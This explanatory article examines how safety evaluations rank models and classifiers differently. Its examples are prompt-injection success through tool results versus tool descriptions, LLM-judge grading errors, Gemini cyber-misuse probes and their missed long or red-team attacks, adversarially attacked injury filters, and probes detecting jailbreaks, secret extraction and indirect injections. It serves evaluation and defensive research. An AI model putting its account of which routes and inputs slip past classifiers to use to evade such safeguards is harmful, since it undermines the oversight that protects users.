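| Model | Attack success through tool results (%) | Attack success through tool descriptions (%) |
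|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |

A developer who tested only tool results would choose GPT-5.4, and one who tested only tool descriptions would prefer GPT-4.1 of these three. A cautious developer might rank the models by the worse of their two scores. That changes fewer pairs, reversing 15 of the 78 from their order on tool results alone. Three of the 13 models had attack success rates of 20% or less through tool results, but only one model, not GPT-5.4, stayed within that limit on both routes.

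Sakib and colleagues changed only the location, so their experiment isolates its effect well. But they tested only two locations and mainly one family of attacks. They also found that the attacker's goal changed the models' relative vulnerability even more than location did, so other attacks could rank the models in yet another order.

The route that did more damage to a model in three groups of tasks also did more damage in the fourth 76.9% of the time. With only 13 models, the confidence interval is wide (59.6% to 92.3%), but earlier tests of a model can suggest which route to test first.

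The attack route can also affect the choice between defences. On three models doing banking tasks, repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with this defence and 51.1% without it. Filtering out tools stopped every attack on both routes, but the agents then completed only 27.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 64.6%.

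### Errors by the grader

For an image classifier, the correct label decides whether an attack succeeded. For a chatbot's written answers, researchers often ask another language model to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its mistakes affect the measured rate:

measured success = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Here α is the true attack success rate, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of harmless answers it flags. The formula equals FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α. If the judge has the same error rates for every candidate and flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, its mistakes shrink the gaps between candidates but don't change their expected order.

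The order can change when the judge's error rates differ between candidates. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. At those error rates, the second system would look safer than the first only if attacks on it succeeded less than 27% of the time.

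A grader can make more errors on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mislabeled one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error on other models. Even an exact-match grader can be unfair. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* checks for benchmarks that rank models by whether they follow the required output format instead of by ability, and it excludes four benchmarks after comparing their rankings with published results.

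*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether the wording of the judge's instructions affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' answers to 400 harmful requests under 12 sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The ranking of the six models varied much less, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89 between pairs of instruction sets.

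Most of the instability was among middle-ranked models. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed between at least two of the 12 sets of instructions in 84% of the samples. This percentage exaggerates the instability, because a sample counts even if only one set gives a different order. In the original results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer under nine sets, GLM-5 was safer under two, and they tied under one. The order of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed in 68% of the samples, but Kimi K2.5 was safer under 11 of the 12 sets and only 0.6 points worse under the other.

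MiniMax M2 had the lowest harmful rate of the six models with every wording, though it tied once, so a developer choosing the safest model would have picked it regardless. When Zhang also varied the judge model, tau fell to 0.74. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which ranking was right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 answers from four models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. For harmful requests sent without disguise, one judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Averaging several judges' verdicts didn't solve the problem, and sometimes nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

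People labelled only the answers that a first automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated about 22% of those as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the obvious refusals that make up most of a typical test, and judges probably do much better on those. The study also found that the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. It doesn't show a similar reversal between candidate models, but one could occur if judge accuracy varies by model.

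### Conditions for a fair comparison

The developer should test every candidate equally hard, with the same number of attempts, the same search budget and the same rule for counting a success. Trying A's known failures on B is a much weaker test of B than the original search was of A. The developer should also choose an attack strength that leaves most scores well away from 0% and 100%, or report results at several strengths. They could also record how long testers take to find a failure, as Ziegler and colleagues did with the injury classifiers described in the next section.

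For a static set, the examples should come from several target models, and the developer should report every candidate's score on each target's examples. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate | Accuracy on A's examples (%) | On B's (%) | On C's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 70 | 68 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 5 |

A test containing only examples collected against A would rank A last, even though A looks like the most robust of the three candidates. The fairest way to compare two candidates here is on examples collected against the third. A beats B on C's examples, A beats C on B's examples, and B beats C on A's examples.

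Leaving each candidate's own examples out of its row average gives the same order here, but it can favour a strong candidate. The examples that fool a strong model are often the hardest, and that model's average would exclude them. Adding target models from outside the pool gives all the candidates a common test. Those models shouldn't be closely related to any candidate, as versions of the same pretrained model would be.

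People also need to check the labels and the test items. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. They found that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that correctly helps with the allowed requests gets a worse safety score.

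If an automated judge grades the answers, people should label a sample of each candidate's answers separately, including some that the judge passed as harmless. With a judge's error rates for each candidate, the developer can estimate the true success rate:

α = (measured success − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

In the example with two equally safe systems, this correction turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%, but it also adds noise. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers labelled for the second system, uncertainty in the judge's error rates alone gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 4.6 points. Distinguishing candidates only a few points apart would take far more labels.

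## What happens when safety classifiers are chosen on validation data?

Safety classifiers screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. A developer has to pick one before knowing what attackers will try. Missing harmful inputs and flagging harmless ones both cause problems, so a classifier is measured by its false negative rate (FNR), the share of harmful inputs it misses, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs it flags.

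### How Google DeepMind chose its Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed classifiers to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. The classifiers are probes, small models that read the internal activations of a larger model. These probes read activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes while processing a prompt, so running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt.

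The team used nine types of data, but only two of them for validation:

| Data type | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless: short security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: multi-turn security conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks: short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
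| Attacks: multi-turn conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks: very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks: published jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks: automated red teaming | no | no | yes |

Even the types that validation and test shared differed in content. The ordinary short prompts in the validation set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all coding requests. Kramár and colleagues chose this difference to avoid tuning decision thresholds on the test distribution. They left long prompts out of training because of the cost, which rose 22-fold for the one probe they did train on them. But cost doesn't explain why validation omitted three types that training included. An appendix has counts of validation examples for five of the seven missing types, but the paper's description of the selection procedure doesn't include them.

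### What choosing among 100 seeds achieved

For each architecture, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The loss is a weighted average of error rates, so 0.025 means a weighted error of 2.5%. The chosen seed's test loss was on average 0.008 lower than that of the seed with the median validation loss. Most of that average came from a few architectures whose results varied widely across seeds, and the median reduction was only 0.003. For one architecture, the chosen seed had a slightly higher test loss than the median seed (0.086 against 0.084), although another of the 100 seeds reached 0.047.

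The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one chosen on validation. Across the ten architectures in the seed comparison, the best seed's test loss was on average 0.021 below the median seed's, so choosing on validation achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. That fraction is the correlation r in the earlier formula for the validation winner's expected score. The estimate of about 0.36 is rough because each architecture provides only one chosen seed, the test losses don't follow a bell curve, and the best seed's lead is partly luck on the test set. Still, it suggests that validation was a weak guide to the test results but usually better than picking a seed at random.

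Architecture mattered far more than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues report a test loss of 0.025 for the best architecture and 0.064 for the simplest, a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt. That difference is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. (They describe 0.025 as the loss of a median seed, but the lowest median in their table is 0.027, which hardly changes the comparison.) They therefore advise developers to put architecture search ahead of extensive seed tuning.

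A developer who follows this advice still needs data that can identify the better architecture, and the comparison above uses test results. The closest published substitute for a validation ranking is the probes' error rates on the two short-prompt types in the test set, the same types used in validation. The 12 probes trained without long prompts form 66 pairs. Combining the two error rates with the paper's weights puts about 15 of those pairs in the opposite order from the error on all nine types, for a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. Rounding in the published figures leaves the order of a few close pairs uncertain.

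The probe that won on the two short types would have been a good choice. Its error on all nine types was 2.53%, and the lowest among the 12 probes was 2.50%. It was designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. But AlphaEvolve's scoring had included some long prompts, which the two-type validation set lacked. Without the two AlphaEvolve designs, three probes are almost tied on the short types, and their errors on all nine types range from 2.50% to 4.50%.

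The winner's curse also affected AlphaEvolve's search. It tried about 2,500 designs, and Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in validation score came from selecting designs that had lucky seeds. The final designs improved on the starting probe by less in the main test than in validation. The team reduced the noise by training each design with several seeds before scoring it.

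### Why long prompts change the order

A probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and combines the scores into one. The test included prompts of up to about a million tokens, and the probes differ mainly in how they handle prompts that long.

The linear probe takes a plain average across tokens, so a short harmful request hidden in a long prompt hardly changes the score. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but its score is still an average over the whole prompt. A third design trains an attention probe and then uses its highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. A short harmful request can then still affect the score, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. As a compromise, the rolling attention probe averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window average.

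The table shows six of the 16 classifiers in the main comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash is itself one of the classifiers, instructed to judge whether a prompt is an attack.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Jailbreaks missed (%) | Red-team prompts missed (%) | Weighted error, all nine types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.06 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
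| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.72 | 4.76 | 11.28 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.88 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5 | 99.13 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 43.97 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.94 | 21.93 |

No classifier is best on every type. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error of the 16 but isn't the best on any type.

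The same paper tests probes on Gemma 2, an open model, using public datasets whose training and test data come from the same distribution. The plain attention probe had the highest median score on these datasets, slightly ahead of the rolling version. On the long-prompt cyber data, the rolling version had an error of 2.64%, against 3.53% for the plain probe. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a clean reversal of the ranking, but a developer who looked only at in-distribution results would have had no reason to prefer the rolling probe.

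### The fewest missed attacks

The probe in the last row of the table looks like the most robust of the 16 classifiers if one counts only missed attacks, but its weighted error is the second worst. It has the lowest FNR on four of the five attack types, though it ties for lowest on long attacks. It misses 3.94% of the red-team prompts, while every other classifier misses at least 14%. But it also flags 43.97% of harmless long prompts and 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

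FNR alone is a poor criterion because a classifier can lower it by flagging more of everything, and one that flags every input has an FNR of zero. Attacks are also rare in real traffic, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than attacks caught. If one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million long prompts contain 100 attacks. At the error rates in the table, the rolling probe would catch 97 of them and flag about 12,000 harmless prompts. The probe in the last row would catch all 100 but flag about 440,000 harmless prompts, or roughly 140,000 more false alarms for each additional attack caught.

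Kramár and colleagues put the two kinds of error on one scale. They give FPR on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of 50, FPR on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and FNR a weight of 5. The published results match this formula:

weighted error = (50·A + 2·B + 5·C)/57.

The weighted average error rate is (50A + 2B + 5C)/57, where A is the average false positive rate on the two ordinary harmless types (short and long), B is the average false positive rate on the two security-related harmless types, and C is the average false negative rate on the five attack types. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.88 + 5 × 11.51)/57, or 2.04%.

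Because A averages two types and C averages five, one percentage point of false alarms on long harmless prompts adds as much to the weighted error as 25 points of missed attacks of a single type. The attention probe misses 87.88% of long attacks, which adds only 1.5 points to its weighted error. The highest-token probe wrongly flags 43.97% of long harmless prompts, which adds 19.3 points.

The ranking even depends on the order of averaging. In the published ranking, the attention probe has an error of 3.53%, ahead of a 20-head version of the rolling probe that takes the highest token, at 4.50%. But the paper's equation can also be read as giving every data type its own full weight. On that reading, the attention probe would fall behind, with an error of about 7.3% compared with about 5.1%.

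An earlier version of the analysis gave the false negative rate (FNR) a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from first place to eighth, although its error rates are the same. The attention probe ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro for third place, even though it misses 92% of long attacks and 60% of multi-turn attacks at its new threshold. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5 because the FNRs were extremely high, and they published both rankings. The right weights depend on the deployment, and a developer who expects many attacks or can easily check flagged prompts should give missed attacks more weight.

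Heavy weights also magnify noise. Of the 812 long harmless prompts in the test set, the rolling probe flags 10 and the AlphaEvolve probe flags 14. That difference of four prompts changes the weighted error by about 0.2 points, more than the 0.14 points that separate the best three probes trained without long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe for further work. They simulated new sets of 100 seeds by resampling the old ones and again picked the seed with the lowest validation loss from each set. The rolling probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of these simulations but beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only 51%. A variant of the rolling probe had a slightly lower test error, but they rejected it because its results varied much more. They chose the seeds on validation data but chose the architecture partly on test results, which is a mild form of oracle selection.

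Kramár and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of prompts on which the rolling probe was least confident. This combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. None of these results measures resistance to a determined attacker, because every classifier received the same fixed prompts. The team says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

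### Injury classifiers that tied on ordinary data

In an older experiment, false positives mattered much less than false negatives. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a filter for a program that continued short stories. The filter had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Rejecting a harmless one did little damage because the program then wrote another. The team set thresholds so strict that the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, and human raters still considered the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

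The team, mostly from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained four classifiers on training sets of equal size. The first set contained only ordinary story excerpts. The second also included examples people had written to fool a classifier, the third added machine-made paraphrases of such examples, and the fourth added examples people had found with the help of software. The team then tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

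| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless excerpts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 2 | 25.5 |
| + human-written attacks | 3 | 27.0 |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8 |
| + software-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5 |

One extra miss in 2,447 is no evidence of a real difference. Detecting a halving of such a low miss rate, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, would take about 58,000 injurious examples for each classifier. Injuries are rare enough in these stories that finding that many would mean labelling well over two million excerpts.

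Attacks revealed clear differences between the classifiers. For contractors with software support, the average time to find a failure rose with each classifier, from 13 minutes for the first to 26 for the fourth. Without the software, it rose from 20 minutes for the first to 44 for the fourth. The comparison was fair by the previous section's standards, since the team assigned contractors a classifier at random each day, didn't tell them which one it was, and spent about the same total time on each.

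The 26-minute figure applies only to these contractors. Ziegler and colleagues report finding more serious failures than the contractors did when they attacked the classifiers themselves, partly because they used different strategies.

A developer with only the results in the table might have broken the tie on missed injuries by choosing the classifier with the lowest FPR. That was the fourth classifier, which was also the most robust, so the regret would have been zero. But the classifier with the second-lowest FPR was the least robust of the four. Across all six pairs, the FPR and robustness rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0, which suggests that the correct choice would have been luck.

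As in the earlier study of text-scoring models, robustness did not come at the expense of ordinary performance.

### Did the injury team select on adversarial examples?

Ziegler and colleagues trained each of the four classifiers 25 times, once for each combination of five random seeds and five learning rates. They kept the run with the lowest false negative rate at a threshold that limited how much the filter changed the stories. Whether this was selection on in-distribution data depends on what the validation set contained.

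Ziegler and colleagues' validation set apparently contained adversarial examples. They list 102,297 ordinary excerpts for validation, along with 253 human-written attacks, 1,734 paraphrases and 1,513 software-assisted attacks. In an appendix, they report a bug that had let 15 of the software-assisted validation attacks into the training data. They count all 1,513 as part of the validation set and say that fixing the bug didn't change their choice of hyperparameters. They don't say which validation examples they used for each of the four classifiers, so the first may have had a different validation set from the fourth.

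If the validation set included all the adversarial examples, they probably determined which run was chosen. About 1,500 of them contained an injury, compared with about 5,100 of the ordinary examples. A run that missed 0.1% of the ordinary injuries and 5% of the adversarial ones would miss about 5 ordinary injuries and 77 adversarial ones. Small differences in robustness would therefore outweigh any difference on ordinary stories.

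The experiment is therefore good evidence that in-distribution tests can miss a twofold difference in robustness between classifiers, but it does not show what happens when a developer picks a run using only in-distribution data.

### Malicious-prompt classifiers on unseen datasets

Many developers build their validation set by pooling public datasets and holding out part of each. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, tested how much this can mislead them. He combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an AI system reads, such as an email. The classifiers were probes, mostly simple linear ones, on open language models.

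Ordinary cross-validation tests a probe on held-out prompts from the datasets it was trained on. Fomin compared this with leaving out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the missing one. Fomin reported the results as AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one.

| Language model under the probe | Cross-validation AUC | Left-out datasets AUC |
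|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Cross-validation overestimated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Gemma ranked first on both tests, but Llama rose from last in cross-validation to second on the other test. A developer choosing among all four models by cross-validation would therefore have picked the best one. Without Gemma, the developer would have picked one of the two Qwen models, which led Llama by 0.2 points in cross-validation but scored 7 or 8 points lower on the other test. Every model had a cross-validation AUC above 0.99, which left very little room to tell them apart.

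Gemma ranks first by AUC, which doesn't depend on a decision threshold, but Llama is more accurate at the default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the Llama probe correctly classified 81.8% of prompts from left-out datasets, compared with 68.3% and 76.2% for Fomin's two Gemma classifiers. A developer who chose Gemma for its AUC and kept the default threshold would therefore have had lower accuracy than with Llama. Fomin also used results on the left-out datasets to choose which layer of each language model to read from, so the figures in the last column are probably a little too high.

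Fomin also compared three kinds of classifier on Llama. A linear classifier using the raw activations had an AUC of 0.912 on left-out datasets. A small neural network had an AUC of 0.841. A linear classifier using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features that people can interpret more easily, had an AUC of 0.838. The study doesn't give cross-validation scores for each kind, so it can't show whether their order changed between cross-validation and the left-out datasets.

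On left-out data, the linear probe on raw activations had the highest average accuracy, 81.8% against 80.1% for the neural network, but it was the outright best on only three of the 17 datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18 for this test). The neural network was best or tied for best on ten. The linear probe's average was higher because of a few large leads, such as 71% against 46% on a set of injections in emails. A developer who mainly expects direct harmful requests could reasonably choose the neural network, which did better on both datasets of that kind.

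### Why cross-validation was too optimistic

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can therefore label these prompts correctly by recognising their source dataset, without detecting an attack. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify the source dataset from the autoencoder features 96.6% of the time.

Single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap, though. On five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the classifier had not seen the dataset in training. One possible reason is that a dataset's style can help predict which of its prompts are malicious without helping to identify malicious prompts in other datasets.

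Fomin looked for shortcut features by checking how much each feature's weight changed when one dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 most heavily weighted autoencoder features on Llama, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign in at least one of these tests. But removing all 14 changed average AUC by only 0.1 points, because the remaining features carried much of the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these particular features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that best identify them, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

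This test measures shifts between existing datasets and doesn't search for new failures of each candidate. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

The same study shows how failing to control FPR can reverse a comparison. Fomin tested the Llama probe against PromptGuard 2, a text classifier from Meta. The probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts at its default threshold, while PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.4%. The table gives the share of attacks each one detected, with the probe at its default threshold and at a stricter one that matches PromptGuard 2's FPR.

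| Attack type | PromptGuard 2, FPR 0.4% | Probe, FPR 6.8% | Probe, FPR 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (%) | 36.7 | 69.7 | 45.8 |
| Jailbreaks (%) | 48.5 | 71.2 | 20.4 |
| Indirect injections (%) | 37.3 | 66.7 | 20.5 |
| Secret extraction (%) | 100.0 | 79.2 | 11.5 |

The probe led PromptGuard 2 on three of the four attack types at its default threshold, but on only one when both had the same FPR. A developer who can accept more false alarms may still prefer the probe. The probe kept most of its lead over LlamaGuard, another Meta classifier, after the same adjustment. With both at an FPR of 3.0%, the probe detected 55.6% of jailbreaks and LlamaGuard detected 28.9%, although LlamaGuard was far ahead on direct harmful requests, 97.4% to 63.9%.

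Of two other text classifiers in the study, one detected at least 96% of every attack type tested but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, while the other flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but detected none of the direct harmful requests. Ranking these two by FNR alone would put the first one ahead, even though it flags too many harmless prompts to be usable.

A false positive rate measured on one kind of traffic may not hold on another. At the default threshold, the Llama probe flagged 17.4% of prompts in a set of harmless office emails and 0.4% in a set of harmless general instructions. Neither set was used in training. The best threshold also varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. If a developer sets two classifiers to the same pooled false positive rate, one could therefore still flag far more than the other of the traffic that matters most to their users.

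### When validation and test labels mean different things

A classifier can also fall in the ranking because the test uses a different definition of harm. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. They labeled the training data by majority vote of seven automated judges. They kept all versions of a question in the same data split so that a classifier couldn't benefit from remembering it. They finished model selection on validation data before running the final test.

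That test used 42,899 answers to prompts from two outside benchmarks, but its labels described the prompts rather than the answers. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the exchange still counts as harmful, so a classifier that correctly recognises the refusal as safe is marked wrong, while one that reacts only to the request is marked right. The validation winner could therefore score below other candidates on this test without being any worse at judging answers.

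The validation labels also had problems. Across the full training collection, the seven judges' agreement was only 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Jeon and colleagues raised it to about 0.8 by removing the disputed answers, which made up 45% of the data. A developer who chose a classifier using only the clear cases that remained would not learn how the candidates handle the disputed ones.

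## Which data should the choice be made on?

The validation set for Google DeepMind's probes covered only two of the nine data types in the test. A developer in that position could instead choose a model by its results on attacks left out of training, on a separate set of unfamiliar data, or on a small sample of real traffic. Each option relies on an assumption about the data the model will meet, and most require extra labels, extra training runs or data that could have gone into training.

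| Selection data | Rule for choosing | Assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | Best score on held-out ID data | Test data resemble training data | None beyond ordinary validation |
| Each source or attack family left out in turn | Best average score on the missing one, then retrain on all | New sources differ from known ones as the known ones differ from each other | One training run per source for every setting |
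| Separate shifted set | Best score on sources never used in training | The validation shift resembles the real one | Labelled data that training can't use |
| Weighted mix | Best weighted sum of ID and shifted scores | The weights suit the deployment | As for a shifted set |
| Worst group | Best score on each candidate's weakest group | The known groups include the real weak points | Group labels and enough examples per group |
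| Small target sample | Best score on a few labelled target examples | The sample represents the target | Access to target inputs, and labelling |
| Oracle | Best score on the test itself | None, but it gives only an upper bound | The test can no longer give a fair result |

### Leaving out one source at a time

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three of these options on DomainBed, their benchmark of seven image datasets. Each dataset has images from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They held out one source for testing, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each of nine training algorithms.

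For ID validation, they set aside 20% of every training source and pooled these portions. For leave-one-source-out validation, they trained one model per training source with that source held out, averaged the accuracies on the held-out sources, and retrained with the best setting on all the training sources. The oracle used validation data from the test source. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training, which minimises average error over all the training examples.

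| Dataset | ID validation (%) | Sources left out (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

ID validation had the higher average for all nine algorithms, by between 2.1 and 5.2 points. But for ordinary training, Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap, and without it the gap is 0.8. In this dataset of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label differently in each source. There are only three sources, so after the test source and one more are left out, each model trains on a single source and cannot learn that colour is unreliable.

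Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that ID validation is the right method, and the oracle results suggest room for improvement, especially on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. (The limits on the oracle described earlier may explain why it scores slightly below ID validation on Office-Home.)

### A separate shifted validation set

Koh and colleagues got a different result on WILDS, where the shifted validation data come from sources that appear in neither training nor the final test. For wildlife photographs, they trained on images from 243 cameras, validated on images from 32 others and tested on images from 48 more. They used the validation score to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping epoch.

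On three of six datasets, choosing the model on shifted data instead of ID data improved the shifted test score. Accuracy on tissue slides rose from 65.8% to 70.3%, accuracy in the worst region on satellite images rose from 31.9% to 32.8%, and the average F1 across animal species rose from 29.8 to 31.0. The other three scores didn't change. Koh and colleagues fairly describe the results as similar or slightly better, since random variation between training runs could explain any one of these gains. Even the 4.5-point gain on tissue slides is less than two standard errors, and it came with a drop in ID accuracy from 98.7% to 93.2%.

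This comparison doesn't account for the training data given up to create the shifted validation set. It applied both rules to models trained on the same data, but a developer without that set could have used the data from those 32 cameras for training.

### The case for validating by source

In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from DomainBed. They trained linear classifiers, mostly on features from fixed pretrained networks, and tuned only the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Validating on left-out sources gave higher test accuracy than ID validation in eight of 11 comparisons and was at most 0.2 points lower in the other three. The average gain was 1.9 points, and the largest was on Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4%.

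ID validation chose weaker regularisation in all 11 comparisons. It rewards a model for fitting details of the known sources, because those details recur in the validation data. The same paper supports this with a bound. For n training sources with m examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

risk on new sources ≤ training risk + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

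R measures how easily the class of models can fit random labels on that number of examples. Two of the terms depend on n but not on m, so collecting more examples from the same sources doesn't reduce them. This is a reason to prefer simpler models when the sources will be new. The bound's numerical value isn't useful, though, because with three sources and δ = 0.05 the last term alone is about 2.35, and the loss can't exceed 1.

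### Why the three studies disagree

Li and colleagues consider their result decisive and blame the conflict on DomainBed's noisy tuning, which used 20 settings and three repeats, too few for neural networks in their view. That probably explains part of the conflict. But their experiments didn't include Colored MNIST, which caused most of the gap in DomainBed. The two studies do conflict on PACS and Terra Incognita, where ID validation worked better in DomainBed and leaving sources out worked better for the linear classifiers.

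DomainBed and WILDS also differ in procedure, which may matter as much as the noise. In DomainBed, the developer retrains after leaving sources out, so no validation set has scored the final network. With a linear classifier this hardly matters, because retraining on the same data gives the same solution. A neural network's result can change with the seed, and a setting's validation score doesn't show whether the retrained network had a good seed. WILDS avoids this problem by testing the same network that did best on the shifted validation set.

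The number of sources also differs. The wildlife score in WILDS covers 32 validation cameras, while DomainBed's cross-validation averages over only a few sources. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain in WILDS was on tissue slides, which come from just five hospitals.

A separate shifted set is the better option for choosing among finished networks or checkpoints, if enough data are available. Leaving sources out is better for choosing a training recipe, and it works best when the recipe gives similar models each time.

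### A weighted mix

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, tested ID, shifted and weighted selection on images with unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes. A model might see yellow apples and green bananas in training and then have to recognise a green apple. They used the training records of more than 3,600 models and found the checkpoint that each rule would have picked. The weighted rule was

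score = ID accuracy + (shifted accuracy − 100)/10.

When choosing a checkpoint, Camposampiero and colleagues count one point of in-distribution accuracy as much as ten points of shifted accuracy. A checkpoint with 99% in-distribution and 40% shifted accuracy therefore narrowly beats one with 98% and 49%. They chose this weight to avoid checkpoints that did well on new combinations but had not yet learned the ordinary task.

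ID selection came closest to the oracle, the best test accuracy at any point in the run, but was still 9.26 points behind on average. Shifted selection was 9.97 points behind. The paper places the weighted rule between them, but also reports that its gap was 0.71 points larger than ID selection's, which would make it equal to shifted selection's. The differences between the rules are small compared with how far they all were from the oracle.

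This experiment concerns checkpoints from the same run, and the paper's other results suggest a different answer for choosing between architectures. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, 14 of the 19 models had an ID validation accuracy of 100%. One of the 14, which uses a separate sub-network for each attribute, averaged 79.9% on the shifted validation set and 84.3% on the test. None of the other 13 exceeded 7% on the shifted validation set or 17.8% on the test. Giving even a small weight to shifted accuracy would have been enough to choose the best of these 14 models, which ID validation accuracy couldn't distinguish.

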